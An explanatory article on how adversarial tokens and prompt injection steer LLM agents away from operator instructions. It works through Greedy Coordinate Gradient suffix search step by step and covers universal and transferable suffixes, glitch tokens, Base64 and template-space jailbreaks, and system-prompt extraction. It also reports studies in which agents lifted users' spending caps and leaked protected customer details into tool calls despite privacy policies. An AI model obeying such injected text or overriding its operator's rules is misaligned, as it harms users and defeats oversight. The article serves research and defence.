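# Adversarial Out-of-Distribution Tokens in an LLM's Context Window: How User-Supplied Text Can Steer an Agent Away from Its Instructions

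## What an agent reads, and who writes it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build agents by running such a model in a loop, in which it calls tools such as an email account or an order database, reads the results and produces the next step. The operator, the company or person that deploys the agent, writes system instructions that set out what the model may and may not do. The model reads these instructions in the same stream as all other text, including messages from users and documents written by strangers, and some of that other text can make it stop following the instructions.

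An adversarial string is text that an attacker, or an optimisation program working for the attacker, has chosen to make the model produce something its operator does not want. Many look like gibberish, with scraps of words, brackets and code in no apparent order. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023, finds them by swapping one small piece of text at a time. Researchers often call the results out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training text. Other attacks use fluent prose, so it is an open question how much the strangeness matters. The wider problem is called prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022, according to David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

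### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, defines tokens as atomic units such as a word or a piece of a word. A common word like "order" is usually one token, while an unusual surname is usually split into several. The context window is the full sequence of tokens the model can use to produce the next one, and it has a maximum length.

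The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(next token | all tokens so far). The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This process produces refusals, poems and requests to use a tool. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then often train it further on text formatted as messages, but that a chat is still a sequence of tokens for the model to continue.

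Suppose a shop puts such a model behind its customer chat. The shop's instructions let the agent look up orders and forbid it to issue refunds, which a human employee must approve. The software has a refund tool all the same, because the shop's staff use it too. A customer asks where order 4417 has got to. When the model is about to answer, its context runs as follows, from the first token to the last:

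| Position | Role label | What it holds | Who controls the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | The shop's rules on orders and refunds, and a description of both tools | Operator |
| 2 | user | The customer's question about order 4417 | User |
| 3 | assistant | A call to the order-lookup tool with the number 4417 | The model |
| 4 | tool | The order record: date, items, status | Operator |
| 5 | tool | The courier's note inside that record: parcel left with a neighbour | Third party |
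| 6 | assistant | Only the label so far; the reply begins after it | The model |

The model receives one continuous sequence of tokens, not separate rows. It wrote the tool call at position 3 itself, token by token. The shop's software then recognised the format, ran the lookup and added the result to the sequence. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

A role label marks the channel through which text arrived, which is not quite the same as its author. The shop's database and the courier share one label in the example. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for such layouts, gives every message exactly one role, yet its user role covers tool results as well as outside input. OpenAI likewise describes the user role as a catch-all for data, and lets developers submit "assistant" messages that no model ever generated. (OpenAI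 also reserves the system label for itself and gives the shop a label of its own, "developer". Elsewhere the operator's text usually carries the system label.)

Third-party text that targets agents can come from companies as well as criminals. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop using prompts to seek local data and operating instructions from AI agents. It had done so as part of its anti-abuse measures, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

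### Labels made of tokens

The labels reach the model through a chat template, a fixed set of formatting rules that joins the messages into one sequence and puts markers around each. Most of the markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries with structural but no linguistic meaning. In many models, the template writes a special token to open a message, then an ordinary word such as "user" or "tool", then the content, then a closing token. Formats differ between models, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse. The labels are part of the text that the model continues, so if a programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it.

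Special tokens do help with security, because an attacker cannot type one. If the customer types the characters of a marker, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens instead of the special one. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that this should make authorship easy to track, since a two-layer network could find the role of any stretch of text by locating the latest special token and reading the role word after it. But ordinary training doesn't force a model to use this method. The style of a customer's question or an order record usually matches its label, so a model that relies on style, or on anything resembling a marker, will be right nearly every time on its training text. The two methods give different results only when someone writes text whose style and label disagree.

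Attention, the part of the model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, carries the label's information to the reply. At each position, the model keeps a long list of numbers that represents the token there and its surroundings. To update the list, attention compares it with the lists at earlier positions, gives each of those positions a weight, and adds a blend of their information in proportion to the weights, which sum to one. The model repeats this in many layers, each with many such comparisons running in parallel. So when the support agent's reply begins, the final position can draw on the shop's refund rule, the customer's question and the courier's note. How much it draws on each depends on what the lists contain, and the calculation has no fixed rule about who wrote the text.

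A standard model therefore has no separate channel for instructions. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) observe in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only markers distinguish the operator's text from a tool's output, and that a malicious command in an email passes through the same attention mechanisms as a legitimate one. Hind, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMON* that programming languages and operating systems keep instructions apart from data, whereas every token a language model generates depends on all the tokens before it.

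David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers for years put commands into web form fields and databases ran them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database never treats a field's contents as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, because inside a language model there is only ever a next token. This doubt applies to models as companies now build them. Edelman and colleagues list several proposed designs that add a role signal to every token or put each role in a separate stream. The designs' inventors report better resistance to injection, but they did not test against forged markers.

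Developers rely on training, rather than a hard barrier, to control which text a model obeys. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks the intended priority of instructions as system, developer, user, then tool. If a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers and a pupil asks for just the answer, the tutor should offer a first step instead. Under the *Model Spec*, text from tools has no authority unless a higher-ranked source delegates it. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) similarly likens the operator to an employer whose reasonable instructions an employee follows without being given reasons, and it treats instructions inside an email or a search result as information, not as commands. By either standard, the support agent should answer the customer and refuse the refund. If the courier's note contained an order to pay a refund, the agent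 should notice the order but not follow it. These documents describe how developers want the model to behave, and an attacker looks for text that makes it behave differently.

### Where the attacker stands

The shop's customer is one possible attacker. A customer controls position 2 in the sequence, sees each reply and can try again with different wording. The author of a retrieved document, such as the delivery note at position 5, is another. This attacker has to write the text in advance and cannot control the customer's question or the shop's rules. Hofer and colleagues treat the context as C(fixed, adversarial), where C is the procedure that embeds the attacker's tokens among text the attacker cannot change. The attacker searches for the adversarial part that makes a chosen output most probable, given the whole context. The inserted text does not have to supply everything the output needs,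 because the tool descriptions and the order number are already in the fixed part. It only has to steer the model into using them.

The attacker's search method depends on their access to the model. Some companies publish their models' weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can calculate which changes to a string are likely to raise the probability of the chosen output, and GCG needs this kind of access. If a model runs only on its owner's servers, the attacker can send text, read the outputs and revise the text. They can also optimise a string on a published model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the closed model.

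An attacker who knows the exact question and order record can tailor the string to them. Otherwise, the attacker needs a universal string, one that works across many requests. Hofer and colleagues assume in both cases that the attacker knows the template and the format of the tools. Security researchers usually make this kind of assumption because a defence should not depend on keeping the design secret.

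The attacker may want the model to give a forbidden answer, such as instructions for making a weapon, or to reveal the shop's private instructions or another customer's address. If the model is an agent, the attacker may also want it to make a tool call, which in the shop's case would issue a refund.

These goals and positions help distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection, two terms that writers often confuse. A jailbreaker, typically the user, tries to get past the model's safety training to obtain prohibited content. Prompt injection exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre calls it direct when the attacker types the malicious instructions into the chat, and indirect when they are in something the model has to read, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. A customer who gets a weapon recipe from the support agent has jailbroken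 it. A customer who persuades it to issue a refund has carried out a direct injection, because refunds are not dangerous in general and only the shop's rule forbids this one. If the command arrives in the courier's note, the injection is indirect and the customer may be its victim. In David C's example of indirect injection, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

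Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in both definition and technique. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) counts a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, for example by posing as system instructions. Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG, a jailbreaking method, to attack agents through the documents they read.

### What a tool call adds

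A chatbot that stops following its instructions produces bad text, which a person still has to read and act on, whereas an agent's output can go straight to a program. The *Model Spec* cautions that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo. David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the shop, that means a stranger with access to the refund system. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine bypassed policies set by users and lifted their spending caps.

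The damage can also be hard to see, because many interfaces show the user the final reply but hide the values that the model put into its tool calls. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether private details would leak through those calls. They gave models an invented customer profile, a harmless task (preparing a product offer) and a memo claiming, with varying degrees of pressure, that the offer required the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. A privacy policy restricted the use of those details in 90 of the trials, and the model still put protected details into the call in 40 of those 90. Under the strictest policy, two DeepSeek configurations leaked nothing, while three Claude configurations leaked in 8 of 18 trials. The sample is small, and the researchers captured the calls locally, so no data was sent out. But the task looked normal throughout,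 and a customer who saw only the replies would have had little reason to suspect a leak.

The result of each call an agent makes goes back into its context and affects later steps, so one successful insertion can shape a whole chain of actions.

Researchers have offered three explanations for why a model that normally follows the shop's rule abandons it when a few tokens appear in the wrong place. The first is that the training that taught the model to refuse and to respect its instructions does not carry over to such unfamiliar text. The second is that the inserted tokens take over the computation inside the model that determines its reply. The third, which Ye and colleagues defend, is that the model infers who wrote a text from how it sounds, so when a stranger's words imitate someone with authority, the model treats them as that person's.

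## How a universal adversarial suffix is found

Much of the evidence for and against these explanations comes from strings found by programs such as GCG. These programs swap tokens in a string by trial and error and keep the swaps that most increase the probability of a chosen reply. Researchers call such a string an adversarial suffix when it comes at the end of a request.

### From triggers to suffixes

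The method predates today's chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that would push a model towards a particular output when added to any input from a dataset. One model they attacked judges whether one sentence follows from another. For pairs where it does, adding a single word cut the model's accuracy from about 90% to under 1%. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut another model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also found a trigger that made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist text even after innocuous input. The same trigger worked on a version of GPT-2 three times the size of the one they had used for the search. Finding a trigger requires access to a model's weights, but anyone can then use it without that access.

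In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same search for a benign purpose. They wanted to know what language models had learned before anyone trained them for a specific task, and they suspected that handwritten prompts underestimated this. Their program looked for tokens that would help a model fill in a blank correctly. On film reviews, a model called RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with the tokens the program found, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt. The best string for that task made no sense to a human reader, which shows that unreadable text can improve a model's performance as well as damage it.

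These methods did badly against chatbots trained to refuse. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested two existing searches in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, changing up to 30 tokens to make a model produce a toxic phrase. The better search succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training. To check whether the low rate was due to the training or to weak searches, they tested the searches on problems known to have solutions, and the searches still failed to find them. They concluded that the attacks were too weak to show whether a model was robust, and conjectured that better ones would succeed.

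A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG is a small change to AutoPrompt. At each step, it tries replacements at every position in the string instead of picking one position. They combined this search with a target that people who wrote jailbreaks by hand already used, and ran it over many requests at once.

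### Scoring a string by the opening of the reply

The search needs a number that measures how close a string is to working. GCG's number is the improbability of a chosen opening for the reply, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If x is the whole context, including the suffix and the template's markers, and t₁ to t_H are the tokens of the opening, the loss is

L(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

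A model certain to produce the opening has a loss of 0. If the opening has three tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the whole opening has a probability of 0.125 and the loss is 2.08, using natural logarithms. The attacker can change only the suffix, and searches for one that makes the loss L as small as possible.

Scoring a complete forbidden answer would be less useful than scoring only its opening, because the attacker would have to know the answer already and the score would penalise every other answer that worked just as well. Checking an opening also takes little compute, since one pass through the model gives the probabilities of all its tokens. But "Sure" alone would be too short. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix could produce it by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke, so their openings repeat the request.

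A few opening tokens are enough because, as Carlini and colleagues noticed, a chatbot that begins a reply with harmful text tends to continue it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this to how safety training works. At each token of a harmful answer, they measured how much chat models' predictions differed from those of the base models they were built from. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

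Other tests by Qi and colleagues support the same conclusion. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of those requests harmfully, but that fell to 2.1% when the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they instead began a chat model's replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

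Their explanation is that training rarely covers a reply that starts badly and then recovers. People who write example replies don't start helping with a burglary and then refuse. In later training, developers score the model's own replies, and once those reliably start with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to correct. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as normal for current models, based on Qi and colleagues' measurements.

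A low loss doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because a reply can begin with the target phrase without giving the attacker what they want. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes some replies that refuse after the target phrase and others that name a dangerous program but supply a safe one.

### One step of the search

There is no token halfway between "tea" and "sea", so GCG can't minimise a function of tokens in the usual way, by moving the inputs a little in the direction that lowers it. Instead, it uses a one-hot encoding, which writes each token of the suffix as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. The model uses that list to look up the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The lookup is a multiplication, so the calculation still works if an entry is 0.01 instead of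 0, even though no real text corresponds to it.

The program can therefore compute a gradient, which here means the rate at which the loss would change if each entry rose slightly. Xu and colleagues give the derivation. If eᵢ is the embedding of the token now at position i and e_v is the embedding of a possible replacement v, the entry for v at position i has the gradient

g(v, i) = ∇L(eᵢ) · e_v,

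and the estimated loss after the swap is

L(now) + ∇L(eᵢ) · (e_v − eᵢ).

One backward pass through the model gives these estimates for every token at every position. For each position, GCG shortlists the tokens with the most negative gradients. It then randomly samples replacements from the combined shortlists, runs the model on each resulting string to get its exact loss, and keeps the string with the lowest loss. The next step computes new gradients for that string and repeats the process.

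It is possible to work through a step by hand with a tiny invented model. Suppose a customer wants the shop's agent to start its reply with "Ahoy", and adds three tokens to the end of a question about an order. The vocabulary for those tokens has four entries, and each has a single number as its embedding: "!" is 0, "tea" is 1, "map" is 2 and "sea" is 3. If a, b and c are the numbers at the three positions, the model computes a score

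s = −2 + 0.2a + 0.5b + c − 0.3c²

and gives "Ahoy" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s). The search starts from "! ! !", where s is −2, the probability is 11.9% and the loss is 2.13.

At this starting point, the loss changes at a rate of −0.18 per unit at the first position, −0.44 at the second and −0.88 at the third. Multiplying by each token's number gives the one-hot gradients. At the second position they are 0 for "!", −0.44 for "tea", −0.88 for "map" and −1.32 for "sea". Because "!" is 0, each of these is also the estimated change in loss from that swap. A shortlist of two tokens per position contains "map" and "sea" every time, which makes six candidates. Suppose the program draws four of them:

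| String after the swap | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of "Ahoy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| map ! ! | 1.77 | 1.78 | 16.8% |
| ! sea ! | 0.81 | 0.97 | 37.8% |
| ! ! map | 0.37 | 1.46 | 23.1% |
| ! ! sea | −0.52 | 1.87 | 15.4% |

The gradient ranks "! ! sea" first, with an estimated loss below zero, which is impossible. The estimate assumes that the slope at "!" continues to "sea", but the c² term bends the curve back long before that. GCG then evaluates the candidates exactly and keeps "! sea !" instead, which more than triples the probability of "Ahoy". A second step could put "map" in the third position and raise that probability to 57%.

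The example also shows how AutoPrompt can miss a better swap. If it had picked the third position for this step, it would not have tried the better swap at the adjacent position, and the lowest loss it could have reached in this step would have been 1.46.

Real searches are far larger. Zou and colleagues used 20-token suffixes on models with vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, possible strings. At each step, GCG shortlisted 5,120 of the roughly 640,000 possible single-token swaps and ran the model on 512 of them. Over 500 steps, it evaluated 256,000 strings, a tiny fraction of the total. This was often enough to find a working suffix, which suggests that working strings are not rare, at least for the models of 2023.

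In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) estimate that one run of the original GCG takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations on the models they tested, which had between 8 and 26 billion weights. A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the run in about 50 minutes.

### From one request to many

A suffix that lowers the loss for one request may be useless for the next. To make it universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over a set of requests, each with its own target opening:

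L(suffix) = L₁(request₁ + suffix) + … + L_m(request_m + suffix).

GCG then runs as before, except that it sums the gradients across requests to choose the shortlists and sums the exact losses to choose the winner. A swap that helps with one request but hurts the others is therefore usually rejected. Before summing the gradients, GCG scales them to the same length so that no single request dominates the shortlist. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones.

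The same sum can run over several models. If the models share a vocabulary, their gradient lists line up entry by entry, so the program can add them directly. The attacker hopes that a string which works on several open models exploits something they share with a closed one.

Universality doesn't depend entirely on this sum. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports on 1,200 suffixes that GCG had optimised for one request each on a small Google model. Most also worked on at least 2% of the other requests tested, which is a low bar, and they varied a lot in strength. The second of the three explanations offers a possible reason, based on the model's internal computation, why some are so much stronger.

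A longer search can also make a string less general. In Zou and colleagues' runs, success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models flattened. They suggest that the string may have overfitted to quirks of the models used in the search. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar pattern when suffixes were tried on other requests. Suffixes that finished with a loss of 1.5 or more, which an attacker might have discarded as failures, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, more often than suffixes with a lower loss.

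### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues wrote a test set called AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. An attack succeeds if the model reproduces a string exactly or makes a reasonable attempt to comply with a request. They tested individual attacks on the first 100 strings and the first 100 requests. For the universal attack, they optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones.

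| Model | Search | Exact strings | Requests, one suffix each | Universal suffix, 25 original requests | Universal suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

GCG's 99 out of 100 on Vicuna is the best-known of these results, but it is weak evidence for GCG's search method because AutoPrompt scored 95. Vicuna was easy to jailbreak once the target was a compliant opening. The methods differed more on two harder tasks, eliciting exact strings and jailbreaking Llama-2, which had stronger safety training.

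The transfer results drew more attention because they concerned commercial products whose weights the researchers didn't have. The researchers optimised suffixes on two related open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them with 388 requests on closed models. The paper's introduction reports success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude.

The detailed results behind these headline figures are 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, counting a request as a success if any of four suffixes worked. The best results for a single short suffix were 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. PaLM-2 also had eight tries at each request, and one harmful reply counted as a success. The 2.1% figure is for Claude 2, while the older Claude 1 reached 47.9%.

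One reason Zou and colleagues suggested for the uneven pattern is that Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model.

Later work casts doubt on the claim that suffixes transfer reliably. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GCG suffixes did not transfer consistently to models such as Llama-2 and Gemma, whose developers had trained them on human preferences between answers. Suffixes optimised on the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 didn't work on the 13-billion-weight version, or vice versa, and some failed even on the models used to optimise them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability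 of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) did find transfer both within and between models, but success depended on the model, the request and the suffix. Suffixes also transferred better from a more strongly aligned model to a weaker one than the reverse.

Success rates on the original models vary widely too. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) collected published figures for GCG on Llama-2-7B that range from 23.7% to 88%, and attributes the spread to the randomness of the search. Part of the gap may come from comparing different experiments. The 88% comes from a paper that tested one universal suffix on the requests it was optimised for, and suffixes for single requests reached 56% in that paper. The measured rate also depends on how answers are scored. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports 93.3% success on one very small model when a program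 checks for refusal phrases, but 62.6% when another language model judges the answers.

The 2023 percentages are best read as historical results. Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. More recently, Hofer and colleagues found that GCG strings optimized on one open model largely failed on newer models from other families.

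The basic finding has held up better than the percentages. Adding twenty tokens to an undisguised harmful request could make a model give answers that its developer had trained it to refuse. Training had made the model far more likely to refuse on ordinary text, but it had not removed the model's ability to give those answers, and a search could find text on which refusal was no longer so likely.

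None of this tests whether a string can override an operator's instructions. Zou and colleagues used each model's default chat template, so there was no operator's rule for the suffix to break. The support agent's model, by contrast, has no specific training against paying refunds, and the prohibition exists only as text at the start of the context. Success against trained refusals doesn't establish how hard it is for a suffix to make the model disregard that text. It could be easier, because there is no specific training to overcome, or harder, because the model can refer to the rule in its context.

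The 2023 experiments didn't involve tools either. A refund call needs the right tool name and order number in the right format, and a compliant opening doesn't guarantee any of that. The exact-string test is the closest to this task, with targets averaging 16 tokens. But in that test the attacker's tokens made up the whole user message, with no genuine question or order record alongside them.

### Better searches since 2025

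Many researchers have published improvements to GCG, but they usually tested them under their own conditions. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 search methods on four open models, with the same limit on computation for each. Two variants of GCG ranked above the original, one that carries over information from earlier gradients and one that changes how the program samples candidates. A version that replaced the gradient with random numbers roughly matched GCG, which suggests that much of GCG's success comes from evaluating candidates exactly. This version still needs the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that the standard "Sure, here is" opening makes the attack less effective. With openings closer to what the model would write if it complied, the typical suffix was over one and a half times as successful on new requests.

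Other work changes how the search uses computing time. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, replaced one long search with many short ones and continued only the most promising. This raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 43.7% to 78.7% and its average on seven other models from 52.5% to 69.7%. Xu and colleagues added a penalty for replies that start with the target and then refuse. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, trained a simple formula to predict the gradient instead of computing it. For a basic attack on embeddings, this produced over six times as many successes per unit of time, though each attempt was less likely to succeed. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote search algorithms that beat more than 30 earlier methods, mostly by recombining those methods.

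An attack may fail only because the search was weak, as Carlini and colleagues warned in 2023. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) examined a model trained to resist prompt injection, on which standard GCG had mostly failed. The same algorithm succeeded when it started from a better string. The 2023 warning still applies to any defence that researchers have tested only with standard GCG.

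## First view: training does not reach unfamiliar text

GCG finds strings that work, but the search doesn't explain why they work. One explanation is that a chatbot's first stage of training, called pretraining, is much broader than its later training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that the abilities a model gains in pretraining extend to more kinds of text than its safety training does, and called this mismatched generalisation. If the model can read a kind of text that its safety training never covered, it may answer a harmful request written that way as if it had never learned to refuse.

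Wei and colleagues' clearest example uses Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Claude v1.3 refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign, but it answered when the same request arrived in Base64. They think it likely that large models learn Base64 in pretraining but see nothing so unnatural in safety training. They inferred this from the models' behaviour, not from the training data.

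They also described a different weakness, competing objectives, in which the attacker sets a model's helpfulness against its safety training. One such attack asks the model to start with a cheerful phrase that would rarely precede a refusal. Attacks based on the two weaknesses succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tested. A GCG suffix may exploit both weaknesses, because its target, "Sure, here is", is that kind of phrase. So a suffix's success doesn't by itself show that the model failed because the text was unfamiliar.

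### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

An input can be unfamiliar because it contains an under-trained token, a vocabulary entry that rarely or never appeared in the training data. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) gives the example of a question about the game studio Nitrome. An older OpenAI model answered correctly when the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome". Deleting one space made the tokenizer produce the single token "TheNitrome", and the model began to discuss curry dishes. Instruction training includes many similar questions, so only the token was unfamiliar.

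A sequence can be improbable even when each of its tokens is common. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) optimised ten-token prompts for Pythia, a model whose training text is public. The prompts included everyday words such as "King", "West" and "five", but most pairs of neighbouring tokens never occurred in the training text.

The third possibility is that pretraining covered a kind of text, such as Base64, but safety and instruction training did not. The gap can be as small as one space. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that adding a space to the end of the chat template reliably made open models answer harmful requests. Spaces are very common tokens, and an extra one leaves the text readable, but chat training had taught the models to reply after a template that ended without it.

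The first view is most plausible as a claim about gaps in later training. On this view, under-trained tokens and improbable sequences matter mainly because safety training is unlikely to have included them.

### Glitch tokens

Under-trained tokens became known through *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, in which Cooper and Watkins reported a set of tokens that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave bizarrely. Many of these "glitch tokens" made GPT-3's output vary at a setting that should have made it identical every time.

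Undertrained tokens exist because developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, using a smaller sample of text. The usual method repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often. A username that appears many times on a web page in the sample can become a single token, and if the model's training text leaves out that page, the model never learns how to handle the token.

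Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find such tokens from a model's weights. In many models, a training step changes a token's input embedding only if the token appears in the text, apart from a routine adjustment that shrinks every embedding slightly. The embedding of an absent token therefore drifts towards zero or stays near its small starting value. Models also use an output embedding to score each token as a candidate for the next position. Training lowers the scores of tokens that don't come next, so it pushes the output embeddings of all the never-used tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of entries known to be unused, call the result u, and compare each token's output embedding e with it:

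C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

A value near 0 means the token points the same way as the unused entries. On OLMo, another model with public training text, these measures correlated closely with how often each token had occurred in that text. Land and Bartolo then prompted models to repeat the suspected tokens, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary failed this test. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although both use the same vocabulary, probably because GPT-J's training text differed more from the text used to build that vocabulary.

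Li and colleagues counted more, 7,895 of 182,517 tokens (4.3%), but their test also counted a token as a glitch if the model misspelled it or miscounted its characters. The problem persists. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and found that on average 612 of the first 1,000 tokens their program selected were glitch tokens. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) notes that developers still rarely identify glitch tokens.

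Adversarial strings consist mostly of tokens other than glitch tokens. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens in their optimised attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Brackets and other punctuation stood out, along with a piece of the model's role markers. A few glitch tokens, such as "Mediabestanden", also recurred, which is striking because Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 in that model's vocabulary of 32,000. The search seems to use glitch tokens when it finds them, but it can produce attacks without them.

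Another, practical reason is that an attacker sends text, not tokens, and the software may split that text into different tokens from those the search found. To reduce this risk, searches use only tokens made of basic keyboard characters, which excludes the broken fragments of other scripts that are common among under-trained tokens.

Geiping and colleagues built a string entirely from non-alphabetic symbols that made the model repeat its system instructions, even though those instructions explicitly told it not to. This is closer to the shop's problem than a jailbreak is, because the string made the model break an operator's rule. The first view can explain this result only if the gap is in the training that teaches a model to respect its operator.

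### Harmful text from gibberish

If safety training does not reach gibberish, gibberish prompts should be about as likely to make a model produce harmful text as harmless text. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) tested this in *Talking Nonsense* on two sizes each of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. They took 800 target sentences, 200 each from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and AdvBench's harmful strings. For each sentence, they ran GCG for 1,000 steps to find a 20-token prompt that would make the model write it. The prompt contained no readable request, and the system message was empty. An attempt succeeded only if the reply included the exact sentence.

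| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Harmful strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

Every model reproduced the harmful sentences most often, but the four sets differed in other ways, so harmful text isn't necessarily inherently easier to elicit. The harmful and Wikipedia sentences were more predictable on average than the headlines and emails. Predictability seems to matter a lot, since the search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a string of random tokens. Length also mattered. Llama-2-7B-Chat reproduced 71% of the sentences with up to 10 tokens, but under 10% of those with more than 22.

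A second comparison by Cherepanova and Zou is harder to explain away. They also asked the models in plain English to repeat each sentence, and measured how probable the sentence then was. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, their averages work out to a typical probability of 8% per token for harmful sentences and 15% for Wikipedia sentences. With the gibberish prompts, the figures were 62% and 55%. Both were expected to rise, since GCG had optimised the gibberish to make the sentences more probable. But in all four models the order also reversed, with harmful sentences becoming more probable than Wikipedia sentences. Whatever made harmful sentences less likely after a plain request had no such effect after gibberish.

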